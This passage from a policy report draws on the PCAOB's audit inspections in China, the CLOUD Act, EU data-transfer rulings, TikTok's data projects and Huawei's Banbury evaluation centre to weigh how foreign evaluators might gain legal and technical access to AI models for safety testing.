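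Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after auditors failed to stop accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must accept these inspections, wherever the firm is. Gensler (2022), then chair of the SEC, calls this the "basic bargain" of the Act in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations of Audit Firms*. He counted more than 50 jurisdictions that complied and two that did not, mainland China and Hong Kong.

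PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers to judge whether the auditor did enough work to support its opinion. They do not audit the company again, so they see its business only as far as the auditor recorded it. An AI regulator doing the equivalent job would read an evaluator's test logs and question its staff, and might never access the model.

### How China kept the papers at home

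In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the SEC's Chinese counterpart, issued rules that limited American regulators' access to audit documents. The commission cited national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Since March 2020, a revised Securities Law has also forbidden anyone to send documents about securities business out of China without official approval.

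These laws allowed disclosure if Chinese officials approved it. The officials insisted on having a cooperative agreement first and on reviewing the audit papers before the PCAOB saw them. Flook (2021), in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*, quotes the board's reply that it had encountered similar legal requirements elsewhere and had signed agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. The board said China was different because it kept taking positions that prevented the two sides from completing or carrying out an agreement.

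The SEC first tried to force the accounting firms to choose which country's law to obey. Between March 2011 and April 2012 it ordered five Chinese firms to produce working papers, and by December 2012 none had sent it any directly, according to the Hong Kong law firm Charltons. Four of the five were the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the "Big Four" that dominate auditing worldwide. The SEC brought a case against all five under section 106 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires foreign auditors to hand over papers on request.

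The firms replied that producing the papers would violate Chinese law and could send their employees to jail. On 22 January 2014 Cameron Elliot, a judge within the SEC, ruled that they had wilfully broken US law. He censured all five firms (Breheny, Huang and colleagues, 2014, *SEC Judge Issues Initial Decision Regarding Chinese Affiliates of the Big Four*) and suspended the Big Four affiliates from SEC work for six months. *US administrative law judge suspends Chinese affiliates of Big Four accounting firms* (2014), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Elliot showed little sympathy for the firms' argument about Chinese law in his 112-page opinion.

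The suspension never took effect. The firms appealed, and in 2015 the four affiliates settled. They accepted a censure and agreed to follow specified steps whenever the SEC asked for similar papers over the next four years. A firm that didn't follow them could face an automatic six-month bar from some audit work.

The case moved the Chinese government a little. After the hearing began in July 2013, the CSRC started passing papers to the SEC under an existing agreement among securities regulators. But the SEC could not easily suspend the Big Four's mainland affiliates, which audited most of the Chinese companies listed in New York. Suspending all four at once would have left those companies and their American shareholders without usable accounts.

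### Why the 2013 memorandum failed

The PCAOB was also pursuing diplomacy, and in May 2013 it signed a memorandum with the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance on exchanging audit documents. FM magazine's *Pact enables US, Chinese regulators to co-operate on enforcement* (2013) reported that the memorandum covered investigations but did not allow cross-border inspections. An investigation starts from a suspicion about a particular audit, while an inspection is a routine check that can find problems nobody suspected.

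Even for investigations, the CSRC could refuse to send papers that contained "sensitive information", and it decided case by case what was sensitive, according to Mondaq's *Implementation of the MOU entered into between US PCAOB and Chinese regulators*. The agreement's usefulness therefore depended on how sparingly the CSRC used that clause. The PCAOB (2013) later added a note to its announcement of the memorandum, stating that Chinese cooperation had not been sufficient for timely access to documents and testimony.

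A pilot programme of inspections began in 2016 but soon reached an impasse over access. In April 2020, the CSRC announced that it had so far given the PCAOB papers on 14 companies, according to *New audit agreement reached by China and U.S*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. By comparison, the PCAOB (2021) found that firms in mainland China and Hong Kong had signed audit reports for 191 companies in 13 months.

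### The delisting clock

In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain listed in New York, admitted that it had invented a large part of its sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. Under the Act, the PCAOB decides each year whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting audit firms "completely". The SEC then lists the companies that use the firms the PCAOB cannot completely inspect. These companies must disclose any government ownership and any Communist Party officials on their boards. If a company is on the list for three consecutive years, the SEC must ban trading in its shares, on exchanges and over the counter.

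The SEC's earlier case had punished accountants who could not release the papers without their government's permission. The Act instead put the penalty for a refusal on companies that the Chinese government wanted to be able to raise money in New York, regardless of fault. A company could escape the ban only by moving to an auditor that the PCAOB was able to inspect. Proving that Chinese law had prevented its auditor from cooperating was no defense, since the Act treated that situation as the reason for the ban.

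Congress also made the threat more credible by leaving the SEC little discretion. In December 2021 the PCAOB decided it lacked complete access and named 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, according to Linklaters' *SEC finalizes Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act rules*. By late September 2022 the SEC had 163 Chinese companies on its list. The first bans were due in 2024. The Congressional Research Service estimated that about 200 companies were exposed, with a combined value of $1.3 trillion, or roughly 2.5% of the American stock market.

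China began to relax its position in April 2022, when it published draft rules that dropped a requirement for Chinese officials to do most on-site inspections themselves and for foreign regulators to rely on the results (Davis Polk, *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*, 2022). That month the CSRC also started providing documents for three investigations that the PCAOB had opened in March. The two sides signed an agreement, the Statement of Protocol, on 26 August.

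The Act probably caused the change. Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB, said that access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created", as quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB gains ‘complete access’ to audit firms in China* (2022). Williams had reasons to praise the legislature that gave her powers, but the Congressional Research Service also thought the Act had probably prompted the deal. The timing supports this view, since negotiation, a pilot scheme and a prosecution had together produced papers on a handful of companies, whereas a general agreement came within 20 months of the Act.

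### The protocol, term by term

The governments have not published the protocol, reportedly because China asked to keep it confidential. Outsiders know its terms from the two sides' summaries, which differ.

| Term | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of files | The PCAOB alone chooses firms, audits and suspected violations | The two sides communicate in advance about inspection plans |
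| Working papers | Inspectors see complete papers, with no redactions | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and pass them on |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors may view some items, such as personal details, under "view only" rules | Special procedures apply, and the two sides must agree on use and protection |
| Retention | The PCAOB keeps what it needs and can share it with the SEC | Chinese data and privacy laws govern transfers |
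| Interviews | The PCAOB questions audit staff directly and makes its own transcripts | Chinese officials take part in interviews and assist |
| Place | Inspectors travel to Hong Kong | Inspectors must work from Hong Kong |

In the autumn of 2022, the PCAOB carried out its first inspections to find out which account was right, and its *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes how it tested each term. The PCAOB chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong, and told nobody until after the protocol was signed. It then picked audits of the kinds that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned enterprises. It started with five audits and added three more during the inspections. Being able to add audits midway helps prevent a firm from tidying up only the papers it expects inspectors to read.

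The Congressional Research Service had noted in September that the first batch included no state-owned companies run by the central government. The PCAOB did not name the companies it looked at, so the two descriptions are hard to compare. Two weeks before the signing, five of the most sensitive state-controlled companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, had announced that they would voluntarily leave the New York Stock Exchange. China may have found it easier to grant access to every file after deciding which companies would leave, because their files would no longer be open to inspection.

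The two governments seem to contradict each other on redactions. The SEC said the protocol allowed no withholding "for any reason". *Cooperation and win-win results*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, said companies would not have to provide audit papers touching on "national economic security". Hogan Lovells' lawyers suggest how both could be true. Chinese rules make the listed company responsible for protecting its secrets, including when it deals with its own auditor. Material that never reaches the auditor never enters the working papers, so an inspector can see the complete file without seeing that material. This has a limit, because an auditor should refuse to approve figures it cannot check, and an inspector can notice when the auditor failed to check them.

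Inspectors ordinarily look at view-only items without taking the data away. Gensler said the PCAOB had used the same method in other countries. According to the American account, inspectors still had the right to retain such data as needed. For everything else, the PCAOB set two dates for transferring documents, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end, and Chinese officials met both.

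The PCAOB gave the CSRC a list of witnesses on 22 August and finished taking their testimony on 11 November, as planned. The PCAOB did not count the presence of Chinese officials in the room as obstruction, though witnesses may speak less freely in front of an official of their own government. All the papers also reached the inspectors through Chinese regulators, as a CSRC spokesman stressed afterwards in remarks carried by Futu (*A spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission answers reporters*). The Chinese government could therefore describe the process as cooperation between regulators, with no foreign authority collecting evidence on its own, while the Americans got the documents they had asked for.

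The Congressional Research Service warned that holding the inspections in Hong Kong kept inspectors at a distance and let China control what reached them. China's Data Security Law restricts data transfers even from the mainland to Hong Kong. More than 30 PCAOB staff nonetheless worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks, read thousands of pages and reported that nothing was missing. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, which reset the three-year countdown to delisting. Later that month Congress shortened the countdown to two years.

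### What the inspections found

The PCAOB published its first reports on KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong in May 2023. Its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits they reviewed and in three of the four PwC audits. Such a deficiency means that the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected that year, about 40% of the audits reviewed had deficiencies of this kind. The inspectors reviewed only eight audits at the two firms and chose them partly for their risk, so the results do not show how good Chinese auditing is in general. The PCAOB also said that it usually finds many problems when it inspects a country for the first time.

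In November 2023 the board fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reported a July 2025 settlement in which the board revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a small Hong Kong firm, and fined it $75,000 over audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies. These fines are small for an industry of this size, but losing registration is much more serious because a firm without it cannot audit companies listed in the United States.

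The better evidence that access improves auditing comes from a 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux, which the SEC's *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022) cites. Lamoreaux compared foreign companies listed in the United States according to whether the PCAOB could inspect their auditors. Audit quality was higher where it could, whether or not the country had its own audit regulator. The study found an association, and governments that let American inspectors in may differ from the rest in other ways. But the result for countries with their own regulator gives some support to doubts that home-state testing is enough.

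By 2026 American officials were less satisfied with the arrangement. Paul Atkins, Gensler's successor at the SEC, told senators in February that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). He wanted to know whether "competent auditors operating by our rules" had robust access. Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) quotes him calling this one of the board's main issues.

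The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China that October. He met the head of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing, and watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai. It was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB since the protocol, according to *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial magazine Caixin. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to keep the agreement going. The inspections in Shanghai suggest that the rule confining American inspectors to Hong Kong has loosened, so four years of routine contact may have earned them access that they could not get in 2022.

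### Would the same threat open an AI model?

The audit dispute is the best evidence that a large market can overcome another country's secrecy law. China removed the conflict by using an approval power it had always had, so the law did not have to give way and no court had to weigh comity. The US government could do the same in Case 1 by granting the developer a licence, and the Chinese government could in Case 3 unless the model contains core data.

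Whether a government consents to foreign inspections depends on conditions that happened to favour the Americans in 2022. The United States controlled a market that Chinese companies needed and could credibly threaten to exclude them. China stood to lose more by refusing than by consenting, and inspectors could do their job without seeing China's real secrets.

#### A market the developer needs

Chinese companies could not easily replace American investors, because the American stock market was 2.6 times the size of the mainland and Hong Kong markets combined. Nor can any company trade on a New York exchange against the SEC's wishes. The EU has similar leverage over the developer in Case 1 if a good part of its revenue comes from Europe, since an American company cannot secretly sell a chatbot to German banks. The EU could also use the justification Gensler gave when he wrote that "it's a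 privilege for foreign issuers to access our markets".

Evaluators have much less leverage in Case 3. AISI and private evaluators do not control access to any market. The AI Office does, but a Chinese developer that keeps its best model private may sell little in Europe. Chinese companies with many European users often have them because they publish their weights, and those models spread without an exchange, a sales office or a contract. The Commission could forbid businesses to build products on such a model, and large firms would probably obey, but nobody could withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded.

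#### A threat that others believe

The United States could threaten to expel companies that made up 2.5% of its stock market because investors had plenty of other shares to buy. European customers have fewer alternatives, since only a few companies build the leading models. If the Commission ordered one of them off the market, European firms would lose a tool that their American competitors kept. Washington might also retaliate, so a developer could reasonably bet that the Commission would settle for a fine.

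The 2020 Act dealt with a similar problem by making the ban automatic. Article 93 of the AI Act only permits the Commission to request a restriction or withdrawal, so every step would be a fresh political decision. The EU could write its own automatic rule, but a timetable of three years, or even two, would be far too long for AI. Anthropic, for example, went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 between June and September 2026. A deadline of a few weeks for each model, however, would leave no time for the kind of negotiation that produced the protocol. It would make more sense to tie the deadline to the home state's conduct, as Congress did. The EU would then assess each year whether the United States allows European evaluations in general, and a developer could not reset the deadline by releasing a new version.

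Someone would also have to judge whether access was complete. The PCAOB sent more than 30 people to inspect eight audits at two firms, nearly as many people as the EU's entire evaluation unit had when enforcement began.

#### What the home state stands to lose

China's choice in 2022 was not especially hard. About 200 companies would have lost their American listings if it had refused inspections. It consented, and the audit papers it gave up do not generally contain state secrets, according to the CSRC itself.

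Copied weights are worth far more than copied audit papers. A thief who steals the audit papers for a retailer's 2021 accounts learns something about the retailer that year but can't run its shops, while a thief who steals a model's weights has the product itself. Leaked audit papers also do less damage as they age. A model loses value too when a better one replaces it, so a home state might be more willing to release an old model's weights, but safety evaluators are seldom worried about old models.

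The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how it ranks these interests. A government prepared to block even API access is unlikely to license a copy of the weights to protect European sales. It withdrew the order within weeks, so commercial and diplomatic harm may influence its decisions, but that harm would have to be very large to get the weights released in Case 1. The same pressure is much more likely to secure an API connection with deep access, which is a smaller concession for the United States.

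China's recent conduct is not encouraging for Case 3 either. When the Commission used its power over the European market to demand data from Nuctech, the Ministry of Justice forbade anyone to cooperate. But that demand affected only one company, while the Americans had threatened 200. China might also see more to gain from cooperating on AI, since its officials say they want Chinese models to spread abroad and have left API access out of their proposed controls. If a European rule made API testing a condition of selling API services, it would require something Chinese export law already allows, so the ministry would have less reason to block it.

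#### Secrets that inspectors can work around

The protocol worked partly because audit working papers can be divided. Inspectors can read a whole file while viewing a few of its pages under stricter rules, and a company can keep a secret contract out of the file altogether. A developer cannot divide model weights this way. If a Chinese developer trained its model on core data, what the model learned from that data is spread through billions of numbers, so the developer cannot redact the sensitive ones and send the rest. It could train a second model without the data, but the evaluator would then be testing a different model.

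Evaluators can study a model's answers and activations while the weights stay with the developer, much as PCAOB inspectors could view restricted data without removing it. The audit precedent therefore supports demands to examine a model far better than demands for a copy. It best supports demands for the developer's test records and for interviews with its staff, because these are closest to what the PCAOB inspects.

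Heavy pressure could also backfire in Case 3. State-owned companies responded to the American threat by delisting from New York, which put their audits out of the PCAOB's reach. A Chinese developer that lost its European API business could respond by publishing the weights, which the proposed rules would license automatically. That would give everyone the access evaluators had asked for, including people who wanted to misuse the model.

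## Data localisation disputes

A developer that cannot send its weights to a foreign evaluator might offer to host a copy in the evaluator's country, or in a third country that both governments trust. Companies have tried similar arrangements for emails and social media records. Moving the server has rarely settled legal disputes, because whether a law applies often depends on who controls the data or who can see it.

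### Location, control and reading

Data localisation is a legal requirement to keep data in a given country or to process it only there. Governments impose it to protect privacy, prevent foreign spying, or give their own police access to the data.

Where data is stored does not determine who controls it or who can read it. Suppose a French hospital keeps its patient records in Paris with an American cloud company. The company can copy or delete the records, and its support engineers in India can read them. A law that only requires the records to be stored in Paris would not restrict the company or the engineers.

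### The emails in Dublin

In 2013 American agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company controlled. According to Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), Microsoft found that the contents were all in its data centre in Dublin, Ireland, and asked the court to cancel the part of the warrant that covered them.

Two judges sided with the government, and Microsoft was in contempt of court until a federal appeals court reversed the decision, holding that Congress had not authorised such warrants to reach emails stored abroad. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018) summarises the foundation's argument in support of Microsoft, that the agents should have asked the Irish government for help. That would have respected Irish sovereignty, but made an American investigation depend on where an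 American company happened to store a file.

Congress settled the dispute in *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act while the case was before the U.S. Supreme Court. The Act requires email and cloud providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. Federal agents then obtained a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case because nothing remained to decide.

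The Act made control of data matter more than its location, which also made conflicts with foreign law more likely. The law firm Shearman notes that the Act therefore gave companies a way to challenge an order that causes such a conflict. The Act serves criminal investigators, so a safety evaluator could not use it to obtain a model.

### Agreements that lift the bans on both sides

American law also kept data from foreign investigators. A British detective who needed a suspect's emails from Google usually had to ask the US government to get them through an American court, because privacy law barred Google from handing them over directly.

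The CLOUD Act lets the United States make agreements that remove its legal bar on American companies answering another country's orders for data. The agreement with Britain, which took effect on 3 October 2022, lets British authorities send an order straight to an American company, which can answer without breaking American law. American orders can go to British companies in the same way. *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) lists the main conditions. The partner country must respect human rights and the rule of law, its demands must concern serious crime, and it may not seek the data of Americans or of anyone in the United States. Each agreement expires after five years unless the governments renew it.

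The agreement does not itself oblige a company to produce data. Any such duty still has to come from the law of the country that issues the order, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *U.S. and U.K. Sign CLOUD Act Agreement* (2019). A similar agreement on AI models would therefore resolve Case 1, where European law already creates the duty and only an American licence is missing. It would do much less in Case 2, because AISI has no power to issue an order and the White House's request was not a legal ban.

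By October 2024 Britain had sent American companies 20,142 requests, nearly all under its surveillance law and mostly for wiretaps, while the United States had sent British companies 63. The British government says the two countries' data access agreement contributed to 368 arrests in the first half of 2024, but the US Justice Department's report on the agreement does not give the share of requests that produced anything useful.

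The US government accepted this imbalance partly because it hoped other countries would stop passing laws that forced American companies to disclose data. In *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits* (2025), Salgado, a former Google executive, told American lawmakers that easing a country's own restrictions "can be a strategic choice that serves national interests". The results are mixed, as Britain still tried to make Apple disable an encryption feature that protects iPhone backups. A home state that licenses model testing to avoid harsher demands could likewise still face them.

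Some British companies hesitated to answer American requests because they feared liability under British data protection law. An agreement on access to AI models would have to be clear enough for a developer's lawyers to rely on it. Such agreements might also spread slowly, since only Britain and Australia had concluded agreements under the CLOUD Act seven years after it passed.

### How the EU judges American safeguards

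The EU restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, but the European Commission can approve a country whose protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* calls this approval an adequacy decision. Without one, a company usually relies on standard contractual clauses, which are promises between the sender and the recipient. It must also check that the law in the recipient's country does not undermine those promises, since a contract cannot bind a foreign intelligence agency.

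The EU's highest court has twice struck down approvals of data transfers to the United States, both times after challenges by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. It annulled the Safe Harbor arrangement in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in the *Schrems II* ruling of 2020. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court did so because American surveillance practices fell short of EU standards on privacy and on people's ability to seek redress.

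President Biden responded by creating a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints about US surveillance, and in 2023 the Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. His appeal was still pending in November 2026.

A newer objection is based on the US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, which ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces companies' privacy promises. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the framework has collapsed, because EU law requires independent oversight and the European Commission's approval relies on the FTC 259 times. The group adds that the review court is part of the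 Justice Department and rests on an order that any president can change.

US and EU officials have played down the FTC ruling's threat to the Data Privacy Framework. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes an American official who said the FTC could still police companies' promises, and a European Commission official who said the ruling mainly concerned commercial uses of data. They run the framework, so they have good reason to defend it. But the earlier arrangements were struck down over government surveillance, and the ruling does not obviously make that problem worse. More than 3,700 organisations were using the framework in November 2026.

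A home state could similarly approve foreign countries or evaluation institutes whose security met a published standard, and let developers give them access without a separate licence each time. The American experience is encouraging because it shows that even a powerful government may change its safeguards to get an approval it values.

Approving destination countries suits continuing access to a model better than the transfer of a copy of its weights. If the EU withdrew its approval of the United States, it could stop future transfers of data, but it would not recover weights that a developer had already sent.

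### TikTok's plans for America and Europe

An adequacy decision concerns a country, but TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, asked governments to trust a company even though they distrusted its home country.

In the United States, TikTok offered a $2 billion plan called Project Texas. TechYes' *Tiktok v garland creators brief first amendment* describes a draft agreement with the government under which a separate American subsidiary would manage operations involving US user data, with close oversight by the agencies that review foreign investments. TikTok said it had already carried out much of the plan voluntarily, but former employees told Fortune magazine that it was "largely cosmetic" and that staff still dealt with ByteDance executives in China.

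American officials rejected the draft. According to The Express Tribune, the Justice Department did not trust ByteDance and doubted that the government had the resources to check its compliance. The Dayton Daily News reported that a Treasury official had also told TikTok a solution would require ByteDance to sell the app and move its source code out of China.

The government's second concern was that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw. Local storage could not have addressed this, because the danger came from control of the software. Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. Midpage's *TikTok Inc. v. Merrick Garland* summarises the appeals court ruling that upheld the law, which the Supreme Court also upheld. The government never signed the agreement, so nobody found out whether the outside oversight would have worked.

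TikTok's European counterpart was Project Clover, which had a budget of €12 billion. TikTok's lawyer told an Irish court that the data was stored outside China but that engineers in China could access it, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok wins temporary reprieve on suspension of data transfers* (2025). The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025), which leads EU privacy supervision of the company, treated that remote access as a transfer to China. In May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million and ordered the company to make the transfers lawful within six months or stop them.

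TikTok had to show that the data was as well protected as it would be in the EU, and the regulator did not have to prove that Chinese officials had read any of it. TikTok's own assessment described Chinese laws that fell short of the EU standard, but the company argued that those laws did not apply to remote access. In April 2025, TikTok weakened its case by admitting that some European data had been on servers in China, contrary to what it had told the inquiry.

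Irish courts let the transfers continue during TikTok's appeal. RTÉ reports that the High Court considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the harm to TikTok from a suspension nearly impossible to quantify. The American developer in Case 1 could use similar reasoning if it asked an EU court to suspend an order to release its weights, since the harm might be permanent.

In June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings against TikTok but cancelled the order to stop the transfers and sent the matter back to the regulator. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that the regulator had not explained its conclusion that Project Clover's privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes), did not justify a milder remedy. It had also refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law. Limits on what foreign staff can read may therefore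 still help TikTok, even though storing the data elsewhere did not make the transfers lawful.

### Where to put a copy of the model

Someone who queries an AI model through an API uses its weights without reading them. TikTok's engineers could read the data itself, so their access was more like that of an evaluator in London who inspects weights on a server in Beijing. China's draft export controls do not cover API use, but if Chinese officials reasoned as the Irish regulator did, the evaluator's inspection would count as an export even though the weights stayed in Beijing.

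In Case 3, the developer could try to avoid the problem by hosting the model in the evaluator's country, but the draft controls apply to sending the weights out of China. Unless all export is barred because core data is involved, the developer's best chance is the automatic licence for its own cloud service abroad.

Storing a copy of the model abroad can ease some legal restrictions. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law covers data stored in mainland China, so it may not apply to a copy that left lawfully. The evaluating state's courts and police could also reach the server, but seizing it would achieve little if the weights were encrypted and only staff in China had the keys.

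Other Chinese laws would still apply to the developer, wherever the server was. The Chinese government could order the developer to close the evaluator's account or forbid it to cooperate with a foreign regulator. American export rules may also require a new licence when a controlled item moves from one foreign country to another, so an American developer could not escape them by sending its model through Ireland.

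Hosting the weights in a neutral country such as Singapore would mainly protect the developer against seizure by the evaluating state. That might make the Chinese government more willing to approve the export, but it would also add a third country's laws. The nationality of the data centre's operator matters too, because if an American cloud company ran it, a US warrant might reach the weights under the CLOUD Act, just as the second warrant reached the emails in Dublin.

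Real neutrality would require an independent custodian to hold the keys. The developer would then give up control of its model, which the automatic licence for its own cloud service probably would not cover.

The table compares the options for a model that is on China's restricted list but did not use core data, assuming the draft takes effect unchanged.

| Arrangement in Case 3 | Chinese export licence | Who could end the evaluator's access |
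|---|---|---|
| API to the developer's servers in China | None | The developer or the Chinese government |
| Developer's own cloud in the evaluating state | Automatic licence possible | The developer, or the Chinese government by ordering it to |
| Developer's own cloud in a neutral state | Automatic licence possible | The same, and the neutral state |
| Independent custodian in a neutral state | Probably an ordinary licence | The custodian or the neutral state |
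| Evaluator's own copy | Ordinary licence | Nobody abroad |

If the evaluator needs more than an API, the best option is probably for the developer to host the model on its own cloud in the evaluating state. This could allow deep tests without giving the evaluator a copy of the model. The evaluator would still have to establish that the hosted model was the same one the developer ran in China. TikTok's mistake about its own servers is a good reason not to rely on the developer's word alone.

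### Test prompts and user logs

An evaluation can also send data to the country where the model is hosted. A European evaluator might test a Chinese model on real job applications, medical questions or conversations from a chatbot's logs. If this material identifies people, sending it to a server in China is a transfer of personal data under European law. Britain has similar rules, which would apply to AISI.

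The European Commission has approved transfers of personal data to Britain and the United States, but not to China. An evaluator sending data to China could use standard contractual clauses, but would have to show that Chinese law did not undermine them. TikTok failed to show this, despite having far more money and lawyers than most evaluators. An evaluator testing an American model can transfer data more easily if the developer has joined the Data Privacy Framework, as long as the framework remains in force.

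Hosting the model in Europe would keep the prompts there only if nobody in China could read them. The contract should therefore require a European server and bar the developer's staff in China from accessing the logs. The AI Office may also be able to use its power over logging to prevent such access.

For most safety tests, the simplest solution is to invent the people in the prompts. An evaluator can test whether a model will help design a virus without using anyone's medical records. Fairness tests are harder because invented job applications may miss patterns that appear in real ones. For these tests, an evaluator may need to remove identifying details from real data or use a model hosted in Europe.

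## Inspection on the developer's premises

In an on-premises inspection, a foreign evaluator travels to the model and works at a place that the developer or its home state controls. The host limits what the evaluator may take away. With remote access, the evaluator stays at home and only prompts and results cross the border, while a transfer gives the evaluator its own copy of the weights. The American inspectors who read Chinese audit papers in Hong Kong were conducting an on-premises inspection.

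Inspectors can read audit papers in any office, but they have to run a model to learn much about it. A closer technical precedent than audit inspection is the source code review centre, a secure room where a technology company lets a foreign government examine the code behind its products.

### Huawei's centre in Banbury

British phone companies began buying equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in the 2000s, and the British government feared that China could use the equipment to spy on calls or shut down networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its staff read Huawei's source code, tested its equipment and reported flaws to the phone companies and to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

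The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016). Huawei paid for it and employed its staff, but the staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires for regular access to top secret material. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to supply the staff.

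A government review kept the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll, partly to preserve their access to the company's code and engineers. But it gave GCHQ a leading role in senior appointments and created an oversight board chaired by a GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei each year.

In its early reports, from 2015 onwards, the board advised the government that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance, because the centre had found serious shortcomings in how Huawei wrote its software.

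The board's 2019 report was more critical. According to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), it identified "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, though the board did not blame Chinese state interference. Li and Soo's *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws rules out Chinese state* reports that Huawei had made no material progress on the earlier complaints. The board's report counted 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in one version of Huawei's base station software. The copies came from four different OpenSSL versions, and an engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily leave it in the others.

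The 2020 report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest, a telecoms news site. The board still had no confidence that Huawei could complete its plan to improve. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) credited the company with fixing many specific problems during 2020 but found "no overall improvement" in its software quality.

The centre made these damaging findings about the company that pays its staff. Government vetting and an outside board seem to have protected the centre's independence fairly well, which is encouraging for any inspection that must happen on a developer's premises.

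### Was it the same code?

The centre had a more basic problem than its funding, because its staff in Banbury read source code while the phone networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. A binary is the file that a machine runs, and a program called a compiler produces it from the source code that programmers write.

To check that the source code it reviewed matched the software installed on the networks, the centre had to build its own binary from that code and compare it with the installed one. That works only if the build is repeatable, meaning that the same source code always produces the same binary, and Huawei's builds were not repeatable. Some differences between two binaries are harmless, such as a date stamp, but reviewers need a great deal of work to tell a harmless difference from a hidden change. Until they could match the files, they could not rule out that the networks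 were running a different program from the one they had reviewed.

Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* says that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that protects British networks, wanted every Huawei product in the country to have repeatable builds. The article also says that Huawei had too little control over third-party software, some of which would lose long-term support in 2020. By 2021, a decade after the evaluation centre opened, the oversight board was reporting progress on matching the binaries.

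By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. In 2020 new American export rules cut the company off from many of its chips, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer vouch for future equipment built with replacements. The government banned new purchases of Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered phone companies to remove what they had already installed by the end of 2027. The centre was good at finding bad engineering, but it could do nothing about a change in the supply chain or Britain's dependence on a company that answered to the Chinese government.

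### Rooms that Microsoft and Kaspersky opened

Microsoft has let governments examine the source code of Windows since 2003. It opened a transparency centre at its headquarters in Redmond in 2014 and later added others in Brussels, Beijing, Singapore and Brazil. Visiting officials can read the code and run analysis tools on it, but they cannot take a copy with them. Microsoft chooses which products to show, and the visitors have no power to demand more.

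Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, opened its first inspection centre in Zurich in 2018, a year after the US government told its agencies to remove the company's products. Visitors can rebuild the software from source and compare it with the version customers download, a check that proved very difficult at Huawei's centre. Kaspersky also moved data processing for many customers to Switzerland.

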